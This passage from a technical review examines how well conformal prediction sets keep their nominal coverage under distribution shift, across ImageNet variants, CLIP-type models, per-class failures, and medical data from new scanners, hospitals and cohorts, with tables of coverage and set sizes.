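The effect of this selection can be estimated from ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of them correctly, and its THR sets cover 89.9%. Even if the sets contain the true class for every correctly classified image, the other 13.8 points of coverage must come from the 23.9% that it misclassifies, so the sets cover at least 58% of the misclassified images. The share is close to 58% if the sets nearly always include the top-ranked class. Selecting only the network's errors would therefore reduce coverage from 90% to roughly 58% without any shift.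 The rest of the fall, to 3%, reflects how unusual the selected photographs are and which 200 classes they come from.

The selection affects related networks too. ResNet-152 has about the same THR coverage as the transformers on ImageNet-V2, but on ImageNet-A its coverage is 18%, compared with 38% to 49% for the transformers. This is probably because ResNet-152 shares more of ResNet-50's errors. ImageNet-A is useful as a stress test, but its results are a poor forecast of coverage on unusual photographs in general, because its images were selected for ResNet-50's errors.

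### Corruptions compared with natural shifts

Simulated corruptions are easy to produce, so it would be convenient if they predicted the effect of natural shifts. Kasa and Taylor's results allow a rough test of this, because some corruptions reduce ResNet-50's accuracy by as much as a natural shift does. The table pairs such corruptions with natural shifts, and the corruption figures are averages over the five severities.

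| Test set | Accuracy | THR coverage | APS coverage | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 36% | 50% | 71% | 27 |
| ImageNet-C, contrast | 36% | 51% | 88% | 178 |
| ImageNet-C, motion blur | 36% | 53% | 86% | 118 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63% | 81% | 86% | 16 |
| ImageNet-C, brightness | 65% | 83% | 90% | 28 |

At equal accuracy, THR coverage is about the same for corruptions and natural shifts, but APS coverage is higher for corruptions. APS sets are four to seven times larger for low-contrast and blurred images than for renditions, so the network must be spreading its probability over more classes on the corrupted images, although it is wrong equally often on both. This comparison is inexact because ImageNet-R, the renditions dataset, has only 200 classes. Comparing ImageNet-V2 with the brightness corruption, which both have all 1,000 classes, shows a difference in the same direction.

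This difference is a problem for anyone who wants to learn a correction from simulated shifts. Yilmaz and Heckel tried to do so in four steps.

1. They took 90 corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images, from 18 types of corruption at five severities.
2. For each version, they computed the threshold that would give the nominal coverage.
3. They trained a small neural network to predict this threshold from the classifier's output probabilities. They tried several summaries of these, including the average top probability and a histogram of the top probabilities.
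4. They used the trained regressor to set thresholds for natural shifts, where it had no labels.

The best regressor used the histogram without its highest bin, but even it did not consistently reduce the coverage gap across nominal rates on the natural ImageNet shifts. At a nominal rate of 90%, all the regressors closed much less of the gap than QTC, Yilmaz and Heckel's method that uses unlabeled target images, which is explained in a later section.

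The table suggests why. A regressor trained on corruptions learns how much the threshold has to change for a given loss of confidence. On renditions the network loses less confidence for the same number of errors, so the predicted change is likely to be too small. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared the entropy of the network's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, with the change in threshold that each dataset required. For mild and moderate shifts, the required change grew roughly in proportion to the entropy or its square, but ImageNet-R needed a steeper function. The severity of a shift may therefore matter as well as its origin, and a formula fitted to mild shifts of either kind could fail on a severe one.

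### Results since 2023

Kasa and colleagues also measured coverage with the threshold kept fixed from the source data. THR coverage on ImageNet-V2 was 80% or 81% for two ResNets and two ViTs. ResNet-50's coverage was again 50% on ImageNet-R and 3% on ImageNet-A. Under the contrast corruption, coverage fell from 83% at the lowest severity to 9% at the highest.

They also tested three natural shifts from outside ImageNet, all with a nominal rate of 90%. Coverage was 84% for animal photographs from camera traps in new places, 84% for microscope images of human cells from new experimental batches, and 87% for satellite images taken several years after the calibration images. These gaps of 3 to 6 points are smaller than the gap on ImageNet-V2. The renditions and selected failures in the ImageNet family are much harsher shifts than these three, which come from ordinary use.

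Foundation models learn general features from very large image collections, so they might withstand shifts better. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 of them and tested three under shift. These were DINOv2-B (a transformer), VICReg (a convolutional network) and a version of CLIP. The first two were trained on images without labels. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a single linear layer on top of it to assign the classes. The table gives coverage in percent at a nominal rate of 90%, with THR before the slash and APS after it.

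| Test set | DINOv2-B | VICReg | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88 / 89 | 87 / 87 | 88 / 86 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 88 / 90 | 83 / 88 | 88 / 90 |
| ImageNet-R | 87 / 91 | 76 / 90 | 89 / 93 |
| ImageNet-A | 65 / 90 | 53 / 88 | 65 / 91 |

These gaps are much smaller than Kasa and Taylor's, but the two studies are not comparable. Fillioux and colleagues say they adapted each model to the shifted test set before calibrating it on ordinary ImageNet, so the linear layer had already learned from labeled target images. Few users have such labels, and those who do could use some of them to recalibrate. The results show that adapting a model to the target does not make a source threshold safe. With THR, the prediction sets of all three models still missed the true label for at least 35% of ImageNet-A images.

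Fillioux and colleagues recommend APS because it kept coverage at or near 90% in most of these tests. But its sets were large on ImageNet-A, averaging between 25 and 60 classes. It also wasn't always the most robust method. With CLIP on ImageNet-V2, APS covered 86.4% of images, while THR covered 87.7%. The average APS set had shrunk from 9.5 classes on ordinary ImageNet to 6.8, so APS lacked its usual advantage of larger sets that grow under shift.

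*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes a way to return more sets with a single class and tests it on more recent networks, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformers Swin and ViT-H. Its ImageNet-V2 experiment used that dataset for tuning, calibration and testing, so there was no shift between source and target. At a nominal rate of 95%, the results matched those on ordinary ImageNet, with more variation because there were fewer images. This confirms that recalibration with target labels works for these networks, but the experiment didn't measure how much coverage they would lose without it.

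*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* shows how much such a recalibration enlarges CLIP's prediction sets. Keeping 90% coverage with THR required 5.2 classes per set on ordinary ImageNet, 9.2 on ImageNet-V2 and 31.2 on ImageNet-A. The model is still usable on ImageNet-V2, where the sets are less than twice as large as on ordinary ImageNet. On ImageNet-A, where only 200 classes occur, a set of 31 rules out little. CLIP's accuracy there is 24%, which suggests that a better model would help more than a new threshold.

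In 2026, Sharma and Dutta audited CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, under changes in both the images and the list of candidate classes. They asked whether adequate marginal coverage also means adequate coverage for each class (see the next section).

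## Classes left uncovered while average coverage looks acceptable

Sharma and Dutta measured 86% marginal coverage on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, slightly below the nominal 90%, but for some classes the prediction sets never contained the true label.

The audit compares CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP at the same model size. Each was trained on a different collection of images paired with text, and Sharma and Dutta used all three as released. They fitted thresholds on half of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then tested those thresholds on the other half and, unchanged, on the shifted test sets. They averaged the results over ten random splits.

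SigLIP gives each class an independent score between 0 and 1. These scores do not sum to 1, so the running total in APS is not a cumulative probability. With the raw scores, APS sets on ordinary photographs averaged 568 of the 1,000 classes. Rescaling the scores into probabilities reduced the average to 5, so the SigLIP results below use the rescaled scores. The table gives marginal coverage with APS, in percent.

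| Test set | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 64.9 | 73.9 |

On ImageNet-Sketch, 41% to 44% of each model's classes had coverage below 90%, little more than the 38% expected by chance. But 10% to 12% of classes fell below 70%, the floor for chance variation. One class in twenty had coverage of at most 52% to 57%, depending on the model, and the worst class had 0% coverage. Undercoverage was milder on ImageNet-R, where 1% to 7% of the 200 classes fell below their floor.

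Some classes do badly even without a shift. On ordinary photographs, where marginal coverage was 90%, the worst class had coverage of about 20%.

### Which classes fail

A class's coverage on the drawings depends largely on how often the model recognizes drawings of that class. Sharma and Dutta ranked the classes by coverage and by accuracy, and the rank correlation was about 0.70 for each model (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relation).

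Correct predictions keep average coverage up. When a model's top choice was right, the prediction set contained the true class 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% when it was wrong. CLIP's top choice was right for 48% of the drawings, so coverage of about 98% on those and 75% on the rest gives the observed 86%.

However, the share of wrong predictions does not fully explain the worst classes. If CLIP's sets covered 75% of the misclassified drawings in every class, even a class that CLIP never recognized would have 75% coverage, which is above the floor. The misclassified drawings in the failing classes must be harder than average. Consistent with this, the true class had a median rank of 5 to 9 in the failing classes and 1 in the others.

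The source data barely indicated which classes would fail. Sharma and Dutta tested whether each class's coverage, accuracy, confidence and true-class probability on ordinary photographs predicted its coverage on drawings. None had a rank correlation above 0.19 with that coverage. They limit this conclusion to the diagnostics they tested, and a combination of several might predict more. A second model is only a partial guide, because the models shared only about 30% of their worst classes.

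### Why source thresholds for each class do not carry over

The standard remedy for uneven coverage is Mondrian calibration, which sets a separate threshold for each class. On ordinary photographs, it raised the worst class's coverage from about 20% to between 52% and 55%, but on the drawings it hardly changed the share of classes below the coverage floor.

To find out why, Sharma and Dutta compared each class's threshold from the photographs with the one it would have needed on the drawings. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.09 and 0.20, and about 55% of classes needed a higher threshold on the drawings. A class that is easy to classify in photographs gets a low threshold. If its drawings are hard to classify, that threshold can exclude the true class more often than a shared one would.

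Noise explains part of the weak correlation. Half of the validation images is about 25 per class, so the threshold for 90% coverage is the second-highest of 25 scores. *Class-conditional conformal prediction with many classes* (Ding et al., 2023) introduced clustered conformal prediction, which reduces this noise by pooling similar classes. Pooling should have helped on the drawings if scarce data were the main problem, but it did not reduce the share of classes below the floor.

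### What the repairs achieved

The table shows five ways of setting the APS threshold for CLIP on ImageNet-Sketch.

| Method | Target data used | Marginal coverage | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared source threshold | None | 86% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Source threshold for each class | None | 87% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Source threshold for each cluster | None | 83% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabeled images | 90% | 0% | 27.9 |
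| Target threshold for each class | Labeled images | 91% | 75% | 39.2 |

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* introduces Conf-OT, which adjusts the class scores of the calibration and target images together. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to bring each class's share of the total score close to its frequency in the calibration data. This restored marginal coverage and cut CLIP's average shortfall per class from 6.8 points to 3.7. But coverage of the worst class stayed at 2% or less under every setting that Sharma and Dutta tried, and running the original code also gave 0%. Unlabeled images can show how often the model predicts a class, but not how often it misses one.

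Another label-free repair made coverage worse. Sharma and Dutta treated the model's top choice for each drawing as its true label and used these guesses to fit a threshold for each class. Marginal coverage fell to between 61% and 71%, and 36% to 57% of classes were below the floor. The guesses are wrong most often in the classes that need the largest correction. For each drawing, the top choice also has the lowest APS score of any class, so thresholds based on it tend to be too low.

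Raising the nominal coverage rate helps the worst class only when the prediction sets become impractically large. At a nominal rate of 99%, CLIP's sets averaged 140 classes and the worst class had 2% coverage. At 99.9%, the sets averaged 453 classes and the worst class reached 31%.

Users can also choose to act only on small prediction sets and pass the other images to a person. With a limit of five classes per set, this kept 47% of the drawings for CLIP, with 88% coverage, and 74% for SigLIP, with 90% coverage. Sharma and Dutta don't report worst-class coverage for the retained drawings, so a class could still have low coverage among them.

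Only thresholds fitted on labeled drawings substantially raised coverage for the worst class. Sharma and Dutta describe its new coverage of 75% as still below nominal, but with 1,000 classes, the lowest measured coverage can be that low by chance alone. The main drawback is that every class needs its own labeled sample.

### The model's share of the failure

Sharma and Dutta caution that their audit cannot fully separate failures of the conformal step from failures of the model's representation (the features it uses to tell classes apart). They attribute a large part of the failures to the representation because coverage closely follows accuracy. If the true class ranks ninth, a set built from the model's ranking can include it only by also including the eight wrong classes ranked above it.

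The choice of conformal method still affects how many classes fall below the coverage floor. With CLIP, 20% of classes did so under RAPS, compared with 12% under APS. Fillioux and colleagues suggest that the RAPS penalty keeps a weak model from expanding its sets enough for difficult classes. Calibrating with target labels raised the worst class's coverage from 0% to 75% without changing the model. Calibration could thus largely correct the low coverage, but it made the sets 47% larger. Reducing that increase would require a model that ranks the difficult classes higher.

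Moving from the smallest to the largest version of each model raised accuracy on the drawings from 48% to 61% for CLIP and from 66% to 73% for SigLIP, but 10% to 13% of classes remained below the floor across all versions. CLIP's average prediction set also shrank from 26.7 classes to 15.2, so the classes that are still difficult for it gain little. Sharma and Dutta also tested six models trained on different image collections. DFN, which had the smallest prediction sets, had the most classes below the floor, at 14.5%.

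Classes can also be poorly covered without a shift when some are harder than others. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models, CLIP had 90% marginal coverage when calibrated on the same dataset, but only 18% coverage in its worst class. The floor for that test was 56%. SigLIP, which is more accurate on these photographs (91% versus 64% for CLIP), had 52% coverage in its worst class.

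Food-101, a set of food photographs, showed almost no such failure until Sharma and Dutta blurred the images. For OpenCLIP, coverage then fell below the 83% floor in 52% of classes. This is weak evidence of a class-specific problem because marginal coverage had dropped to 81%, and a uniform drop to that level would put more than half of the classes below the floor.

### Shifts where source thresholds for each class help

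Separate source thresholds for each class work better under some other shifts. Han, Qu and colleagues compared them with a shared source threshold in six settings, using THR at 90% nominal coverage (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026).

Three settings involve recognizing actions from the movements of a person's skeleton. The source is NTU-60, which has 60 actions, and the target has new people, new camera views or recordings from another dataset, N-UCLA. The other three settings use CLIP models to classify images. In one, the target is noisy versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-100. In the other two, the target is real photographs, after calibration on clip art (Office-Home) or sketches (DomainNet).

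The table shows coverage in percent, first with the shared threshold and then with a separate threshold for each class. Han and colleagues averaged each class's coverage over ten random splits, then found the worst-covered class and the mean coverage of the worst-covered tenth of classes.

| Shift | Marginal | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 88.1 → 88.1 | 73.5 → 81.0 | 69.9 → 77.2 | 3.9 → 4.7 |
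| NTU-60, new views | 92.4 → 92.8 | 82.6 → 89.7 | 80.3 → 87.5 | 4.2 → 5.2 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA | 50.1 → 49.4 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 83.8 → 82.4 | 56.4 → 70.6 | 38.7 → 66.9 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 98.1 → 97.4 | 81.5 → 89.3 | 19.2 → 86.4 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97.2 → 94.5 | 86.9 → 78.0 | 45.6 → 61.7 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

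With the shared threshold, marginal coverage on Office-Home was 98%, well above the nominal rate, but coverage for the worst class was only 19%. Separate thresholds raised that class's coverage to 86% but doubled the size of the prediction sets.

They also helped with the noisy CIFAR-100 images and with new people and views in NTU-60. In these three settings, the weakest tenth improved in all ten splits. Mostly the same classes probably stayed hard under these shifts, whereas the change from photographs to drawings changed which classes were hard. More calibration data may also have helped, since NTU-60 has about 334 source calibration cases per class, compared with about 25 in Sharma and Dutta's audit.

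On N-UCLA, both methods failed, with marginal coverage of about 50% and almost none for the worst of the five shared actions. On DomainNet, separate thresholds improved coverage for the worst class but lowered it by 9 points for the weakest tenth of classes, and the prediction sets nearly tripled in size.

Han and colleagues found nothing in the source thresholds alone that predicts which of these outcomes will occur. They also proved that unlabeled target data cannot determine the outcome without an assumption about how source and target are related. Deciding whether to use separate thresholds therefore requires either a well-supported assumption of this kind or some labeled target cases on which to compare the two methods.

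### Grouping images by likelihood

Thresholds can also vary by a property of the image instead of its class. *The Surprising Utility of Group Partitioning in Improving Conformal Prediction* (Thopalli, Narayanaswamy and Thiagarajan, 2025) grouped images by how likely they were under a model of the training data and fitted one threshold per group. A blurred photograph would usually fall into a less likely group than a clear one and could get a higher threshold.

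In the ImageNet tests, half the images in both the calibration and test sets were corrupted, so marginal coverage was close to 90% for every method. The tests therefore measure how evenly a recalibrated predictor's coverage is distributed, but not how far coverage would fall under a corruption absent from the calibration data.

The table gives results for a Swin transformer with THR and six likelihood groups, averaged over the corruptions in ImageNet-C. One gap is the average distance from 90% coverage across the groups, and the other is the average distance across the classes, both in percentage points.

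| Thresholds | Set size | Gap across groups | Gap across classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared | 10.9 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| One for each class | 21.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| One for each cluster of classes | 13.6 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| One for each likelihood group | 24.7 | 1.7 | 6.1 |

Thopalli and colleagues conclude that likelihood groups outperform class-based methods. This is true of the coverage gap across likelihood groups, but the method sets its thresholds on those same groups. Across classes, it reduced the gap by only 0.4 points compared with the shared threshold, and it more than doubled the set size. The class gaps also include chance variation. With 50 test images per class, even a predictor with exactly 90% coverage in every class would show an average gap of about 3.3 points.

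Class thresholds did much better on PACS, which has only seven classes, shown in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Thopalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs, then calibrated and tested it on a labeled mixture of photographs and sketches. With THR, a separate threshold for each class reduced the coverage gap across classes from 11.5 points to 1.6 and the average set size from 3.5 classes to 2.9. Likelihood groups only reduced the gap to 10.9 points and barely changed the set size.

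## Coverage across hospitals, scanners and patient populations

A new hospital often has different scanners, a different mix of patients and different people labeling the data, all at the same time, and any of these changes can lower coverage. A few research groups held some of these factors fixed, which allows rough estimates of their separate effects.

### The same slides on a second scanner

Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, built a system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies from a Stockholm screening trial. They fitted it on 2,152 images from an Aperio scanner and tested it on Hamamatsu images of 449 other biopsies, which had also been scanned on the Aperio. The observed error rate exceeded the nominal rate at every level. When fitting and testing used the same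 scanner, the error rate on these 449 biopsies did not differ significantly from nominal. Both tests used the same tissue and labels, so the change of scanner alone caused the loss of coverage.

Two further test sets came from different laboratories as well as different scanners: 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital. Observed error differed significantly from expected error on both. The same pathologist graded the Karolinska slides and all the source slides, so a change of grader cannot explain the result there. The Stavanger slides were graded locally, and differences in grading may have contributed. The proportion of benign biopsies also changed, from 54% in the training data to 33% at Karolinska and 71% at Stavanger. But Olsson and colleagues used separate thresholds for benign and cancerous tissue, which should protect coverage from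 a pure label shift.

These results show that coverage changed, but not by how much. Olsson and colleagues plotted expected against observed error over the whole range of miss rates and tested the difference with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With a large sample, this test can detect even a small difference, so the significant result at Stavanger doesn't mean the gap was large.

### New cameras for skin and retina

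*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage* (2026) measured how much coverage fell when the imaging device changed. The target dataset was PAD-UFES-20, a collection of smartphone photographs of skin lesions. With class-specific thresholds and a nominal coverage of 90%, coverage averaged 90.4% on source images and 84.2% on the photographs. The standard deviation across five training runs rose from 1.2 to 5.2 points, so coverage on the photographs in a single run could be well above or below the average.

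The sets grew from an average of 1.56 diagnoses to 1.89, and the share containing exactly one fell from 51% to 26%. A stricter rule for accepting the model's answer kept 32% of source cases, with 98% accuracy, but only 12% of smartphone cases, with 93% accuracy.

A classifier can be less accurate at a new hospital with the same type of scanner than at new sites with different scanners. In *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026) trained a network on retinal scans from Heidelberg Spectralis scanners at several centers and tested it on scans from the same type of scanner at a hospital in Tehran. Its F2 score, an accuracy measure that gives extra weight to missed disease, was about 73%. The best of their four transfers, which involved both new scanners and new sites, scored 93%. These scores measure the classifier's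 accuracy, not its coverage.

### A different mix of disease

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) simulated a label shift by resampling a test set, and coverage no longer met its guarantee. The paper recommends matching the calibration data to the target's class frequencies if known in advance, for example from past patient records.

The mix of tissue types can also change within a class. Olsson and colleagues tested their system on 179 biopsies with rare tissue types, such as benign growths that resemble cancer. At a nominal coverage of 99.9%, the prediction sets missed the true diagnosis in three cases (1.7%). Coverage stayed this high because 80% of the sets contained both "benign" and "cancer", compared with 22% on ordinary biopsies. A finite threshold at 99.9% also requires 999 calibration cases per class, but the study had only 471 benign and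 366 cancerous ones.

Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, measured how results for each disease grade changed on a new cohort. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). They used 366 images for calibration and 366 for testing from APTOS, a collection of retinal photographs from an Indian eye hospital. The new cohort was IDRiD, 455 photographs from another Indian clinic.

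Besides the usual scores, Hasan and colleagues tested an ordinal score. It starts from the most probable grade and adds neighboring grades one at a time, so a set that contains grades 1 and 3 also contains grade 2. The table gives results at a nominal coverage of 90%, averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Score | Coverage on APTOS | Coverage on IDRiD | Severe cases (grade 3) on IDRiD | Set size on IDRiD |
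|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | THR | 91% | 66% | 30% | 1.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | RAPS | 92% | 67% | 33% | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | APS | 93% | 71% | 43% | 1.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Ordinal | 94% | 77% | 71% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | THR | 92% | 68% | 45% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | RAPS | 93% | 72% | 53% | 1.9 |
| ResNet-50 | APS | 95% | 81% | 64% | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinal | 96% | 86% | 88% | 2.5 |

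The ordinal score improves coverage for severe cases (grade 3) because an interval that reaches from moderate (grade 2) to proliferative disease (grade 4) must include them. Grade 4 is at the end of the scale, so it does not benefit in this way. With EfficientNet-B0, coverage for grade 4 was 69% with the ordinal score and 71% with APS.

Severe disease (grade 3) makes up 5% of the APTOS training images and 18% of IDRiD, but this difference explains only part of the drop in coverage. With EfficientNet-B0 and APS, coverage on IDRiD was 43% for grade 3 and 71% for grade 4, which implies about 79% for the other three grades together. Reweighting these groups to their APTOS shares would raise marginal coverage from 71% to about 76%, still 14 points below nominal. Most of the gap therefore comes from lower coverage within the grades, due to differences in the images, patients or grading.

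Results on a second target dataset, Messidor-2, support this estimate. Only 4% of its 1,744 images show severe disease, about the same share as in APTOS, but the coverage of a transformer calibrated on APTOS with APS fell from 92% to 63%, with a standard deviation of 13 points across training runs. Messidor-2's labels come from an adjudication process, so differences in grading could still be a cause.

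### Labels that depend on the cohort

Pancreatic tumors have two main molecular subtypes, classical and basal-like, which respond differently to chemotherapy. In *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on gene expression in 140 tumors from one US research program, CPTAC, and tested it on 150 from another, TCGA. The table shows coverage on TCGA and, in brackets, the share of patients whose prediction set was empty or contained both subtypes. The results in all four rows were obtained with a separate threshold for each subtype.

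| Calibration data | Nominal 95% | Nominal 90% | Nominal 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CPTAC tumors | 85% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 85% (1%) |
| The same, with covariate weights | 85% (1%) | 85% (1%) | 82% (12%) |
| 70 CPTAC tumors | 93% (20%) | 82% (8%) | 77% (17%) |
| 37 TCGA tumors | 98% (61%) | 97% (50%) | 89% (7%) |

Two other conformal methods did no better at the 95% target, with coverage of 85% and 78%. Yasar and colleagues attribute the plateau near 85% to the shift between cohorts, but 85% is also the classifier's accuracy on TCGA. Nearly every set in the first row holds exactly one subtype, so coverage in that row can only match the accuracy. With this classifier, 95% coverage requires returning both subtypes for at least one patient in ten.

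The small calibration sample probably explains part of this failure. The smaller class had only nine calibration cases, fewer than the 19 needed for a finite threshold at 95%. Yasar and colleagues used the plain 95% quantile of those nine scores, which is finite but too low. If no scores are tied, this threshold would cover at most 90% of that class on average, even with no shift.

They argue against this explanation because calibrating on 70 CPTAC tumors did not restore coverage at all three levels. But at 95%, the larger sample reduced the gap from 10 points to under 2. With 70 calibration and 150 test cases, the 8-point gap at 90% is just under two standard deviations of the variation expected by chance. The evidence for a harmful shift is therefore weaker than the plateau suggests.

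If there was such a shift, the labels are a likely cause. Yasar and colleagues labeled each tumor by comparing the average activity of two groups of genes, after standardizing the values within its own cohort. Borderline tumors with the same gene expression could therefore be labeled classical in one cohort and basal-like in the other, which is a conditional shift. TCGA also had more tumors near the boundary. The labels differed from those assigned by PurIST, a fixed rule, for 21% of CPTAC tumors and 29% of TCGA tumors.

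This would also explain why covariate weighting helped so little. Weighting corrects for differences in the inputs, and the two cohorts differed little on the genes that define the subtypes. A classifier trained to tell the cohorts apart using those genes did only slightly better than chance.

### A new population and record system

The largest loss of coverage occurred in a test of kidney-disease models. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers on records from a hospital in Vellore, India, covering 400 patients, 62.5% of whom had chronic kidney disease. The calibration set had 60 patients and the source test set had 61. The target was the public demonstration sample of MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. The sample contains 100 patients, 97 of whom had the necessary creatinine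 measurement. The table uses THR at a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Model | Source coverage | MIMIC-IV coverage | MIMIC-IV set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 97% | 21% | 0.80 |
| XGBoost | 97% | 23% | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine | 92% | 22% | 0.94 |
| Naive Bayes | 98% | 25% | 0.99 |

Logistic regression gave a single answer for each of the 97 MIMIC-IV patients and was right for 23 of them (24%). Exactly 23 patients had kidney disease, so this result would be consistent with the model classifying everyone as ill. Always answering "no kidney disease" would have given 76% coverage.

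The lower prevalence, which Eniolade lists as one cause, cannot produce a fall this large on its own. The random forest's prediction sets missed the true label for only two of the 61 source test patients. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, the sets covered 91% of the healthy patients and all the sick ones. With MIMIC-IV's mix of patients, those rates would still give 93% coverage.

The inputs and labels changed much more. MIMIC-IV had no data for seven of the 24 input features, including appetite, swelling and several urine tests, so Eniolade filled each with a typical value from the training data. The source labels were recorded diagnoses, but for MIMIC-IV, Eniolade counted patients as having chronic kidney disease if their estimated kidney filtration rate, calculated from creatinine, was below 60. Chronic disease requires reduced function for at least three months, which measurements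 from a single admission cannot establish.

A sample of 97 is large enough to rule out 90% coverage, because the binomial standard deviation at 24% coverage is only about 4 points. But the sample is too small and too different from the source to separate the causes or to predict coverage at a real clinic. Eniolade describes the evaluation as a stress test, not a clinical validation. The models' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones fell from perfect to roughly chance, so a new threshold could restore coverage only by returning both labels for many patients.

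### Transfers between intensive care units

Evidence from many hospitals is more useful for judging how often coverage fails. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* (Tuwani and Beam, 2023) used eICU, a database of admissions to 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For each of three prediction tasks, Tuwani and Beam trained and calibrated a model at one hospital and tested it at another. They compared ordinary conformal prediction with a weighted version that uses unlabeled patient data from the target hospital to correct for covariate shift. Nominal coverage was 90%.

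| Prediction | Hospitals | Transfers below 90%, ordinary | Transfers below 90%, weighted | Set size, ordinary | Set size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 16 | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Eight medical conditions | 7 | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 15 | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 34.0 |

The share of transfers below 90% exaggerates the problem, because about half would fall below it by chance even if true coverage were exactly 90%. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. For death and length of stay, the gaps ranged from about 1 to 30 percentage points with ordinary conformal prediction.

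Weighting removed most of the undercoverage, but the resulting prediction sets and intervals were large. The sets for death averaged 1.64 of the two possible answers, so at least 64% of patients got both. For the eight conditions, the weighted sets often included every possible label. The intervals for length of stay averaged 34 days, although the median stay in the database was 2.3 days.

Tuwani and Beam take the success of weighting as evidence that covariate shift is the main difference between hospitals. The set sizes weaken this argument, because very wide sets have high coverage under almost any shift. Better evidence that the inputs differ comes from a classifier that could tell which of two hospitals a patient came from with an average AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result doesn't rule out a conditional shift as well, and Tuwani and Beam suggest that other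 shifts may explain the poorer results for the eight conditions.

The study also measured coverage in six ethnic groups. For predictions of death, the ordinary sets reached 90% coverage in one group, and the weighted sets did so in five. For length of stay, weighting improved coverage but did not bring it to the target.

Hospitals also differ in which tests they record. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) grouped patients by whether a selected measurement was present and gave each group its own threshold. They predicted death with three models, across eICU hospitals and across care units in the hospital behind MIMIC-IV. In all six settings, the worst group's average coverage gap was smaller with separate thresholds than with one shared threshold, by a median of 1.9 points.

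Pooling patients from several hospitals can favor the wrong method. Suppose the target is 90% coverage among patients with a recorded lactate test, and two hospitals have equal numbers of these patients. One method covers 98% at the first hospital and 82% at the second, while another covers 88% at both. The pooled figures are 90% and 88%, so the first method looks better, even though its coverage at the second hospital is 8 points below the target. This shortfall is visible only when coverage is reported separately for each hospital.

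### Where coverage held

Coverage held up on new patients in a lymphoma study. Papangelou, Kyriakidis and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable machine learning models in genomic medicine using conformal prediction*, trained a model to recognize three molecular subtypes from gene expression. At a nominal coverage of 95%, its prediction sets covered 95.2% of source test cases and 96.7% of 789 samples from a separate dataset. The sets contained more than one subtype for 36% of the source cases and 38% of the external ones, so coverage did not depend on a large increase in uncertain answers. Even without the 77 external sets that listed all three subtypes, coverage was about 96%.

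The two datasets differed on a statistical test (p = 0.017), and Papangelou and colleagues conclude that their predictor can generalize to data with a different distribution. But the shift was mild, since both datasets came from preserved tissue measured on the same model of gene-expression array, and the underlying classifier's error rates were almost identical (16.3% and 16.4%). A detectable difference in the inputs does not necessarily reduce coverage if the task remains equally difficult.

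Results for sepsis are harder to interpret because some of the cohorts are small. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted death from gene expression in blood and held out each of four patient cohorts in turn. They found that models using 50 summary scores for biological pathways gave more reliable uncertainty estimates on new cohorts than models using 7,660 individual genes. Two of the cohorts had 51 and 35 patients, so the binomial standard deviation of their measured coverage is 4 and 5 percentage points respectively if true coverage is 90%.

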